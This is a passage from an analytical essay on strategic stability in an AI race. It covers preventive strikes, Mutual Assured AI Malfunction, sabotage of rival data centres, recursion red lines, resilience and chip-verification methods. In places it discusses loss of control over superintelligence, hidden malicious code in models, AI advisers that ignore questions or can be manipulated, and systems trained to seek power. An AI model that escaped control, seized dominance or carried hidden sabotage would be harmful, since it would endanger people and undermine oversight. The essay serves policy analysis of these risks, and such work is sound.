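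The decision looks right in hindsight. China has never used its bomb, and within eight years an American president was visiting Beijing. Other governments have also held back from attacking first. In 1954 the Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war against the Soviet Union. In 1969, after fighting on their border with China, Soviet officials sounded out the United States about a possible strike on Chinese nuclear sites, but did not carry it out. The Clinton administration considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 and made a deal instead. That deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, so restraint has not always kept a rival from getting the weapon.

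These leaders could reassure themselves that a rival's first few bombs would not be decisive. A government facing a superintelligence may not have that reassurance. If Fearon is right that even AGI could not disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, a study like the State Department's could reach a similar conclusion about AI. But someone would have to write it before the crisis, and leaders would have to believe it.

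### What people do in exercises

No government has yet faced this choice over AI, so researchers have asked people to act it out. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* describes Intelligence Rising, a board game that a group of academics has run and refined since 2019. Four teams usually play, representing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, and a shortened one about three. The group also built an online version, but online players lost interest or answered their email.

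The game's developers reported that a race usually begins between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over the years. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that the results are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

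Players of the AI 2027 tabletop exercise often chose covert sabotage over open attack. This fits the calculation about whether to strike first, since covert methods seem less likely to start a war.

Exercises like these are better at showing which options occur to people than how often leaders would choose them. Players know the game is about an AI race, so they have already accepted a premise that real officials might dismiss as science fiction. They also lose nothing if a war breaks out, so players who want excitement may give too little weight to escalation, the input that most affects the strike calculation. Players who dislike starting wars even in a game would bias the results the other way.

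Real leaders may have AI advisers. George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared an AI playing the US National Security Council with human decision-makers in an imagined crisis. The AI consistently offered a broad, well-organised range of responses, and occasionally recommended something the people would have adopted had they thought of it. But it answered some prompts incompletely and ignored specific questions, which raised doubts about using it in a real crisis without regular human intervention.

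AI models have improved since 2024, and a newer one would probably ignore fewer questions, but better answers would not prove that it understood the opponent. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks that an AI programmed to treat everyone as a rational actor might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. They also worry that leaders under time pressure would rely too heavily on such a system, and that an enemy might manipulate it.

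## Whether the threat of sabotage deters or provokes

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to get the benefits of sabotage through the threat alone. If every government expects its rivals to disable any project that comes close to dominance, perhaps none will start such a project. Critics reply that the same expectation could lead a government to hide its project, speed it up or attack first.

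### How MAIM would work

A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear that the rival would use the system to dominate others or lose control of it and cause a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues think the government would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, which they consider feasible while such projects depend on a few huge data centres. The rival can foresee this, so it has a reason to develop AI only as fast as others will tolerate.

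Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation will arise without a treaty. Their TIME opinion piece, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts that MAIM will "become the default regime" as governments recognize the possibility. In a September 2025 reply to critics in AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja add that spies and military hackers need little encouragement, because watching a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job.

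An unplanned standoff could easily go wrong, so the paper recommends ways to make it more stable. Governments would make their escalation steps known, from spying up to missile strikes, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals inspect these centres, so that rivals would be less likely to attack one that only ran chatbots for the public.

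Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments avoid hardening their AI projects against attack. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences. Each country stayed vulnerable, so neither had to fear that the other could attack without facing retaliation. Under MAIM, a country that buried its data centres would be harder to stop, and its rivals might conclude that it was preparing to race.

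This advice is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper's strategy, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A laboratory would need security strong enough to stop a terrorist group but weak enough to let in a foreign government's hackers. Such a standard is imaginable given RAND's graded security levels, but a weakness left open for one intruder may also let in others.

### A forecast and a recommendation

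Wildeford and Delaney could not tell whether the paper was predicting how states would behave or urging them to behave that way. A defender of the paper, commenting on their article, agreed that the paper could have been clearer. On the defender's reading, it predicts that states, which can already watch and cripple one another's largest AI projects, will have reason to do so if a rival pulls far ahead or seems likely to lose control. It also recommends that states preserve this vulnerability as technology changes, for example by agreeing to keep their compute in a few large sites even when they could spread it out.

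The paper's summary also changed. The March version, posted online as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, said that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the April version said they "may threaten to sabotage" them. The difference matters because a state that has to carry out its threat has failed to deter its rival.

Oscar Delaney later assigned probabilities to the forecast in his essay for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Besides his 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, he gave a 60% chance that this fear would lead it to sabotage American AI, delaying it by at least six months. He gave a 60% chance that the United States would respond to such sabotage by backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance of the whole sequence.

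A six-month delay is hard to achieve. In the earlier example of a developer whose progress was proportional to its compute, losing 40% of its chips for a year delayed it by only 4.8 months. If the chance of a six-month delay were 30% instead of 60%, Delaney's total would fall to about 13%.

Governments have shown little sign so far of acting as the forecast suggests. In April 2025 David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, asked why nobody was already using threats or sabotage to stop AI progress, apart from American limits on chip exports. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* found in February 2026 that American officials assumed they could stay ahead. Most reports on Chinese thinking described a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. The forecast could still be right, since no developer has announced a full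 intelligence recursion, but its "default" refers to what governments might do in a future emergency.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. In Tan's simple model of MAD, a first strike costs I to launch and has a probability π of disarming the enemy. The attacker gains V if the strike works and suffers destruction D if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

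Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has an even chance of working, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify it. If the chance is one in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910. Submarines that can survive almost any attack push π, the chance of success, towards zero, and then hardly any prize is large enough.

Tan thinks nothing similar restrains the race to AGI, because in his model the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues have much the same fear about superintelligence, so a state that relies on MAIM has to act before the rival project is finished, whereas a nuclear power can wait until it is attacked.

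| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| Time of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What each side needs to keep | Weapons that survive an attack | The ability to damage the rival's project |
| What each side needs to see | Missiles in flight | Progress inside laboratories |
| Effect of the response | Destruction of the attacker's country | A delay of uncertain length |

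Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. His point also weakens the comparison with the 1972 treaty, because the treaty kept both countries vulnerable to retaliation, while MAIM would keep their AI projects vulnerable to a first strike.

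Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and near-certain devastation in return. They think MAIM clearly lacks some of these and may lack the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these are standards for retaliation, while MAIM relies on pre-emption. A state that wants to stop a project does not need to survive an attack or work out who launched it. They add that MAD succeeded even though the world never fully met its theoretical conditions, and that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can build a system to verify one another's restraint.

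That fairly answers the seven-point comparison but not Mazarr's objection, because it leaves MAIM dependent on readiness to strike first. The TIME article had also blurred the distinction by urging the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising project would "provoke retaliation".

Writing three months after the June 2025 bombing, Hendrycks and Khoja preferred to compare MAIM with America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison looks weaker now. The strikes seem to have delayed the programme, but Iran responded by hiding more of it, which reduced the transparency that MAIM needs. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

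### Red lines that nobody can see

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence, based partly on earlier work by Mazarr. They fall into three groups:

- **Red lines.** The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line. The state making the threat can monitor the line and communicate it clearly.
- **Credibility.** The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat and willing to do so.
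- **Costs against gains.** The threatened cost outweighs what the rival could gain, and the rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

He considers the lack of clear red lines MAIM's main weakness. Hendrycks's preferred line is an intelligence recursion. The paper's appendix lists other worrying capabilities, such as expert-level virology and very sophisticated cyberattacks.

A full recursion, in which AI does all of the research, is a late place to draw the line. Suppose AI does its share of the research 100 times as fast as people would. When AI does half the work, the whole project moves about twice as fast as it would with people alone. At 90% it moves about nine times as fast, and at 99% about 50 times. A laboratory that kept people for the last 1% would therefore work at about half the speed of a full recursion without crossing the line. Real projects would speed up less, because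 experiments take time to run however clever the researcher is, but projects just short of the line would still be very similar to those just past it.

A state can also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic called salami slicing. If each new model makes research 20% faster than the last, ten models make it about six times as fast, without the sudden jump a rival might be watching for. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps like these, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment gives anyone absolute power.

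If Mazarr is right, MAIM is less likely to be triggered but also less necessary. The dangerous case is progress that looks gradual for years and then accelerates within a few months. The defender who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article has this case in mind, because a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a very large gap in capability.

Abecassis sees several difficulties with governments drawing the line earlier, at AI capable of running a recursion. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the line would cover ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve a good deal after training, when its developers refine it or give it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge a model's current and potential abilities from a distance.

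Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure. They have never said exactly how devastating it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Laws use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Delaney adds the example of Russian aircraft and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that none would be.

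These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but restraint is easier in them than in AI. Russia can stay out of NATO airspace, and China can leave the American grid alone, without giving up much. An AI company cannot improve its products without moving closer to a recursion, so it will keep testing how close it can get. If China would attack once AI was doing 80% of a laboratory's research, but American officials believed the limit was 95%, the Americans could cross China's line while thinking they were well below it.

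Courts settle the meaning of "reasonable" over many cases, but Washington and Beijing have no court to settle their disputes. Hendrycks and Khoja would rely on regular talks to clarify what would provoke sabotage. If those failed, the first small acts of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. This might work if the rival noticed the sabotage and understood it as a warning, but covert sabotage is designed to go unnoticed.

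### Whether there would be time to respond

Even a clear line is useless if the project succeeds before anyone can react. Abecassis and Arnold both worry that a recursion could be that fast. Bostrom's fastest scenario, which Arnold cites in AI Frontiers, takes minutes, hours or days, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years.

Suppose a government needs a month to notice a recursion, another month to confirm it, and two weeks to approve and launch an attack. If the recursion takes six months, the attack comes with three and a half months to spare. If it takes two months, the attack comes two weeks too late. The government could save time by skipping the confirmation, but this would lead to more false alarms.

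As a fallback in case a recursion proves too fast, Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that the inspections they propose could help governments enforce an earlier line with more room for error. That brings them closer to Abecassis, who would draw the line at the advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute that come before a dangerous system.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the threat of an attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a government needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line that would trigger an attack, but can only get them by threatening that attack. He thinks the government would have to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and that its rival would probably resist this as blackmail.

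The problem is less circular than he suggests, because a government can begin with ordinary spying. It might learn enough to make its rival nervous but not enough to justify an attack. It could also make its threat depend on whether the rival admits inspectors, which is easy to observe. But a country with nothing to hide might also refuse, to protect its military and commercial secrets. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated for decades before they allowed each other's inspectors into missile bases, so threats alone seem unlikely to produce inspections quickly.

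### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

The evidence on how quickly projects recover mostly supports Abecassis, who doubts that sabotage could do more than slow a determined rival. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, makes a related argument. In Mazarr's summary, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

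That is probably true, but a state may not need to hit hundreds of targets. If only three or four sites were large enough to run a recursion, damaging those could interrupt it. The critics' point becomes stronger as the number of suitable sites grows.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are sceptical that hacking would be an effective alternative to missiles, because cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars involving countries with excellent hackers.

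Willingness is a separate problem, and Delaney thinks China becomes much less likely to use a method of sabotage as its severity increases. His list of possible Chinese methods, in order of severity, starts with cyberattacks and includes hiring American criminals to cut a data centre's cables, repeatedly assassinating leading researchers, and firing conventional missiles. It ends with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the continent and could set AI back by years.

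The methods that a state would most readily use are therefore the least likely to work. Suppose American officials see an 80% chance that China would try covert cyberattacks on an American AI project, and a 10% chance that such attacks would stop it. They also see a 10% chance that China would fire missiles, and a 60% chance that those would succeed. The project then has an 8% chance of being stopped by cyberattacks and a 6% chance of being stopped by missiles. If the two threats are independent, the combined chance is about 14%.

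Wildeford and Delaney think the target of sabotage could deter it by threatening to retaliate. America's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China's leaders might decide not to sabotage an American project because they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same American threat to show that vague red lines can work. But if that threat has protected the power grid, it should also help protect American data centres from China. Their best example of a successful ambiguous threat is therefore a reason to doubt that anyone would carry out the sabotage MAIM depends on.

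Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. Many people now regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous, but mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. They suggest that governments could consider such a bid an act of war.

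If governments came to agree that a bid for dominance in AI was grounds for war, threats of sabotage would be more believable. They would also be more dangerous, because each side could then treat the other's research as a reason to go to war. The American and Chinese governments would still have to agree on which projects were bids for dominance. Americans would probably see a training run by an American company as ordinary business, even if the Chinese government saw it as such a bid.

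Abecassis accepts that starting with small attacks could help a state show that it was serious. Delaney thinks China might need to do this because it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, and the Americans might otherwise assume it was bluffing. But a rival might ignore an attack that was small enough to be safe, and the state would then have to choose between a larger attack and a humiliating retreat.

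### Whether the threat costs enough

Even a believable threat of sabotage fails to deter a state if the prize is large enough. Abecassis thinks a mere delay would hardly deter a state that expected to win permanent security or feared permanent subjugation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses its project whether it stops to avoid sabotage or presses on and is sabotaged, so it may as well press on.

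Let G be the gain from a successful project, L the loss if sabotage stops it, and R the value of holding back. If s is the chance that sabotage works, pressing on is worth (1 − s)G − sL on average. A state that only compares this average with R will hold back if s is greater than (G − R)/(G + L). The table sets G at 100.

| Situation | Value of holding back | Loss if sabotage works | Chance of success needed to deter |
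|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back means giving up the project for nothing | 0 | 10 | 91% |
| Holding back allows slower development that both sides share | 40 | 10 | 55% |
| The saboteur also destroys other valuable assets | 0 | 110 | 48% |
| Holding back lets the rival dominate | −50 | 10 | No chance is high enough |

In the first row, which is the critics' case, sabotage would have to be almost certain to work. The 14% in the earlier example is far too low. In the third row, the saboteur makes up for weak sabotage by threatening other targets, such as ports or military bases. Abecassis warns of this shift from denial to punishment. Scholars generally consider threats of punishment less stable and more likely to escalate.

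Hendrycks and Khoja are closer to the second row. They aim to discourage especially risky methods, such as a recursion, which would leave a state free to develop AI in other ways. A state that holds back then gives up much less. They argue that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to press on, because the rival might choose safer methods to reduce the risk of attack. If it hardened its project instead, it would have less money for research and would reveal its intentions.

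Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from starting a recursion depends on how fast the safer methods are. A state gives up little by keeping people in charge of AI research if that is nearly as fast as a recursion, but if a recursion is ten times as fast, choosing the safer method looks more like surrender.

The last row shows why the threat must be mutual. A state will not hold back if it expects its rival to keep developing AI and dominate it. Delaney observes that if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. He thinks that if China were frightened enough to attack, it would also be willing to limit its own AI development in return for American restraint. Verification would then matter as much as sabotage, since neither side would hold back for long without knowing that the other was too.

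Real leaders consider more than average outcomes. Abecassis allows that a cautious government might hold back because it fears losing a huge investment or starting a war, even if racing looked better on average. But fear might instead drive leaders to take risks they would normally refuse. A government might also let private companies continue just to avoid being blamed for losing the race.

Domestic politics could also prevent a deal. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents to call any American concession weak. In a later essay, Delaney suggests that the government could avoid this by saying that it is slowing down because of its own concerns about safety, without mentioning the Chinese threat.

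China could also hinder the United States without damaging anything. If it claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American model, the Americans might be unable to prove otherwise. Delaney points out that they might then not trust the model with sensitive military work, which would make it harder to turn superintelligence into dominance. But a state could easily make this claim falsely, so the Americans would eventually learn to discount it.

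### What could turn deterrence into an attack

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that MAIM would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would scrutinize the other's work with near paranoia. Rendall and colleagues warn that fears of a first strike, even unjustified ones, could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival that fortified its project and refused to negotiate as having confirmed its belligerent intentions. But fortification is weaker evidence of those intentions if many harmless projects also fortify. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is preparing a bid for dominance, and a 90% chance that it would bury its data centres if it were. If only 10% of harmless rivals would bury theirs, then seeing the rival do so raises the chance of a bid to 50%. If 60% of harmless rivals would, the chance rises only to about 14%.

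There are more harmless reasons to harden data centres now than when the paper appeared, so a state that still treated every fortified one as a bid for dominance would often be wrong. Iran's attacks on Amazon in 2026 showed that any large data centre can become a target in a war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making American AI more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice.

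A country can also protect its project by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe this, along with hardening and secrecy, as a possible American alternative to accepting MAIM. It would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory, but they call it risky. The paper's defender in the comments considers it plausible but destabilising.

Fortifications take time to build, which creates pressure to attack before they are finished. In the earlier example of a justified strike, an attack with a 70% chance of success had an expected benefit of 56 and an expected loss of 41. If a bunker cut the chance of success to 20%, the expected benefit would fall to 16. The government would have no reason to attack once the bunker was complete, so it might attack during construction, perhaps before it knew what the building was for.

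Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could probably block the attack. A leader that expects sabotage therefore has a reason to hurry, and it could do so by cutting its safety work. Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

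Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say better cyber defence could have a similar effect. A leading project might use many AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software. Better surveillance could also make it harder to recruit insiders or tamper with equipment. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A state that wrongly believed a data centre held its rival's most advanced project would then have to choose between doing nothing and bombing it.

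This is one of the stronger objections to MAIM, because it holds even if no one behaves badly. AI companies have good reasons to protect their models from thieves, and in 2026 AI made it much easier for them to find flaws in their own code. Each security improvement removes some of the options a rival has between a diplomatic complaint and a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this is why states should agree not to harden their projects. But such an agreement would require companies to leave known flaws unfixed, which would be hard to verify and hard to justify to customers.

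The victim of sabotage might also blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a bid for dominance no matter who the saboteur is. They are right about deterrence, but after an attack the victim will want to punish someone. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. If Russian hackers ruined an American training run during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might well blame China.

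Mueller notes, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the quieter methods preferred under MAIM are also the hardest to attribute. They are therefore the most likely to provoke retaliation against an innocent country. The victim might even blame a foreign government for an accident.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it. A government that had never taken the idea seriously might see a warning attack as unprovoked aggression. They recall a worry from the nuclear age that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President Kennedy is said to have expressed it in cruder words during the Cuban missile crisis, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

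MAIM would also weaken over time, because better chips and algorithms will let developers build equally capable AI with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that large data centres will eventually be unnecessary for building dangerous AI, and MAIM could at best delay dangerous AI until then. If a project needs 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year, it would need about 3,100 after five years, and investigators would have to search a great many ordinary data centres to find it.

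The delay might be valuable because researchers could use it to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that governments in a long standoff might train their AI systems to defeat a powerful enemy, which could make the systems more inclined to seek power. But governments would probably want AI that favoured their own side anyway, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this danger.

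### What the disagreement is about

Some of these disputes are factual. If a recursion takes a year and needs one giant data centre, sabotage has a good chance of interrupting it. If it takes a few weeks or can move between many sites, MAIM will probably fail. Further evidence on how quickly AI speeds up research, how long developers take to recover from attacks and how much spies can see could reasonably change minds. The evidence so far favours the critics' view that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it and that there is no obvious place to draw a red line.

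Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because the participants compare MAIM with different alternatives. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with a secretive, heavily fortified race in which governments would have the same reasons to attack but no agreed steps or means of inspection, so they blame the race itself for the danger of a mistaken attack. Abecassis compares MAIM with an arrangement that stops advanced AI much earlier, and Mazarr compares it with a mutual promise by the two governments not to attack each other's projects.

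Suppose the chance of a catastrophe, whether a major war or a runaway AI, is 40% in an unrestrained race, 25% under MAIM and 10% under an agreed halt. Suppose also that a government must choose between setting up MAIM and trying to negotiate a halt, and that failed negotiations would lead to the race. Negotiating is the better choice only if it is more than 50% likely to succeed. Two people who accept all three risk estimates can therefore disagree about MAIM because one is more hopeful about diplomacy.

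Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say they cannot determine whether deterrence under MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

Delaney points out that the choice between MAIM and an American race also depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how a future shared with China compares with one dominated by the United States. Someone who prefers MAIM should want remote data centres and only moderate security, while someone who prefers the race should want hardened data centres and a firm promise of retaliation.

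The choice between the rival proposals is also less stark than it appears. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a halt would need some way to detect and stop cheating, and that deterrence could provide it. Abecassis would keep the threat of force but apply it earlier, for example to enforce a ban on large concentrations of compute. He disagrees with them largely about what should trigger an attack. Mazarr disagrees more fundamentally, because he doubts that threatening to attack first can make anyone safer.

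Talking about escalation and building data centres away from cities, as MAIM proposes, would be useful whether or not threats of sabotage deterred anyone, and inspections would also help to enforce a halt. The case for MAIM's advice not to harden AI projects against sabotage is much weaker. The advice asks a country to leave its most valuable technology exposed in the hope that its rivals will do the same, and it offers little protection if they don't.

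## Ways to make a first strike less tempting

Under MAIM, governments would leave their AI projects open to attack. Other proposals try to make attacking less attractive by changing something a government would weigh before it struck. In the invented case for striking, the attacker saw an 80% chance that its rival's project was decisive and a 70% chance that an attack would stop it. The expected benefit was 56 and the expected loss 41, so a proposal succeeds in that case if it makes the benefit smaller than the loss.

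### Surviving a rival's lead

Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is driven by the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their "AGI Rideout" strategy aims to avoid disaster however AGI arrives and to keep future leaders' options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI might produce.

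Proposals for making a first strike less tempting draw on developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. For example, missile submarines could survive an attack, so neither superpower had to fire early for fear of losing its weapons.

The two halves of the strategy influence different governments. Backups and dispersed data centres lower China's chance of stopping American AI. Defences against Chinese AI-enabled weapons reduce what Americans would lose if China got ahead, which gives the United States less reason to attack China. If both countries followed the strategy, each would have a lower chance of a successful attack and less reason to attempt one. Suppose the chance of success fell from 70% to 60% and the loss from living under a dominant rival fell from 100 to 85. Neither change alone would bring the expected benefit of attacking below the expected loss from attacking, but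 together they would cut the benefit to 40.8, just below that loss.

The strategy could also weaken the belief that moving first brings a lasting advantage. In the exercises that Predd and colleagues describe, that belief made some advisers more aggressive.

But a country can only prepare for threats it can imagine. It can stockpile vaccines and patch its power grid, but it is hard to see how it would prepare for a weapon that only a superintelligence could invent. The strategy also doesn't slow AI development, so it does little to reassure a government whose main fear is that its rival will lose control of a system.

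Resilience also has commercial value. RAND suggested in July 2026 that, as damaging AI incidents become more common, the ability to manage them could give a company or a country a strategic advantage. That gives governments a selfish reason to pay for resilience. It could also worry a rival, since a country that copes well with accidents can deploy AI faster.

### When hardening looks like a bid for dominance

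Supporters of MAIM would object, with some justification, that a country which protects its data centres appears to be preparing to race. If hardening cut the attack's chance of success from 70% to 50% and changed nothing else, the expected benefit would fall to 40 and the attacker would not strike. If it also raised the attacker's belief that the project was decisive from 80% to 95%, the benefit would be 47.5 and the attacker would still strike. Hardening would have to cut the chance of success to about 43% to make up for the suspicion it caused.

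A country can choose defensive measures that cause less suspicion. A spare electrical transformer helps a data centre recover from a drone strike, but it doesn't help train a model any faster. Storing an extra copy of a model at a distant site or improving security at hospitals and ports also protects the country without speeding up training. A huge underground training centre causes more suspicion because it adds to the country's ability to race as well as to its safety. A government could also apply one published protection standard to every large data centre, including those that serve banks and shops, so that a centre's defences revealed little about its purpose.

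A rival may be tempted to attack before defences are complete, so it is safer to build them while nobody thinks a breakthrough is close.

These measures don't help a government that wants to be able to stop a reckless project, because a copy of the model at a distant site would let a dangerous system survive an attack. Resilience would calm that government only if the other side also accepted some limit on what it built.

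### Promises not to attack

Mazarr combines resilience with restraint in a proposal he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and Washington would make this its public doctrine. Each country would try to learn as much as possible about the other's progress and get better at identifying who was behind an attack. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most important, it would prepare its data centres and the wider society to keep working through attacks and accidents.

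He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and the Soviet Union's record supports this. In 1982 it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. East German military records made available after reunification showed that the Warsaw Pact had kept rehearsing early nuclear strikes, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993. A government that plans to break a promise can make it as easily as one that means to keep it, so a rival can learn very little from the promise alone.

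An assurance is more believable if giving it would harm a dishonest government. For example, a government with something to hide risks exposure if it lets foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Sharing benefits early can work the same way. MIRI's essay on MAIM recommends research on combining threats with inducements and credible promises to share benefits. Computing power that China received this year would be more convincing than a promised share of the profits from a future superintelligence, because the Americans could not take back what China had already gained from it.

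A promise not to attack also addresses only the leader's fear. The laggard wants to know what the leader will do with its advantage, and Mazarr suggests that the United States could show restraint in how it uses new AI capabilities. Fearon's commitment problem applies here, since a country may show restraint for years and stop once it is strong enough.

Mazarr replies that power will shift gradually, partly because scientists must validate discoveries and factories must make new products. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, state A's chance of winning a war rose from 50% to 80% in a single year, and B attacked at once. If A's chance instead rises by six percentage points a year for five years, A ends up just as strong, but B never has a reason to attack, because each year A can offer B enough to make up for the small loss of power to come.

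Mazarr's plan is therefore strongest if AI advances at the pace he expects, and weakest if an intelligence recursion takes a few months. It does include protection in case he is wrong, because he wants each side to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools" after an attack. In the case for striking, the attacker would hold back if it expected to lose more than about 15 from retaliation short of war. But the threat of retaliation is weaker when the victim might not be able to identify the saboteur, or even tell sabotage from a bug.

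Some parts of the plan also conflict with each other. Mazarr's methods of resilience include hiding parts of the AI industry, which would make American assurances harder to check. If both governments insist on never falling decisively behind, they will keep racing.

### Drawing the line earlier

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis proposes stopping a dangerous project long before it could begin a recursion. Governments would limit the manufacture of advanced chips or the number anyone could gather in one place. He describes this as preventing advanced AI altogether, whereas MAIM tries to deter its most dangerous uses while development continues.

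Breaches of early limits are easier to see and leave more time to respond. A response that takes two and a half months would be too slow for a two-month recursion but quick enough for a chip factory or data centre that takes two years to build. A government could also attribute the breach with confidence, because building a chip factory has to be deliberate.

The limit also restricts harmless work. Chips that could train a superintelligence also run search engines, translate documents and help scientists, and Abecassis acknowledges that his approach would delay some of AI's other benefits. A government could reduce this loss by allowing large sites that only run approved models, but inspectors would then have to confirm what the chips were doing, a difficulty early limits are supposed to avoid.

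A threat to enforce an early limit may also be less believable. An attack on a half-built factory is likely to succeed, but the factory is a long way from being decisive. If the attack had a 90% chance of success and the attacker saw a 20% chance that the factory would lead to a decisive project, the expected benefit would be 18, well below the expected loss of 41. A government would probably not risk war for that. It might if both countries had signed an agreement, because a breach would then be evidence of what the builder intended.

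China would also object, because Huawei produces far less computing capacity than Nvidia and freezing production at current levels would preserve a large American advantage. The limits would also have to tighten over time as better algorithms made it possible to build the same system with fewer chips.

### Checking what a rival is doing

Any agreed limit depends on each side being able to check the other. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) divides the methods of checking into those a country can use alone and those that need the other's cooperation. The table compares the main ones.

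| Method | What it could confirm | What it would miss | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The size of a site and whether it is running | What the chips are doing | In regular use |
| Chip location checks | That a chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Chips without the feature, and what any chip is doing | Nvidia announced optional software for owners in December 2025 |
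| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips and how they are connected | Sites that the country has not declared | The United States and China have announced no agreement on it |
| AI inspectors | Whether code or training records break a rule | Records that the developer withheld or faked | A proposal |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by timing its reply, because the speed of light limits how far a signal can travel in a given time. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply reaches a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the chip must be within about 400 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy. The check also fails if someone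 extracts the key, and it works on Huawei's chips only if Huawei builds in the same feature.

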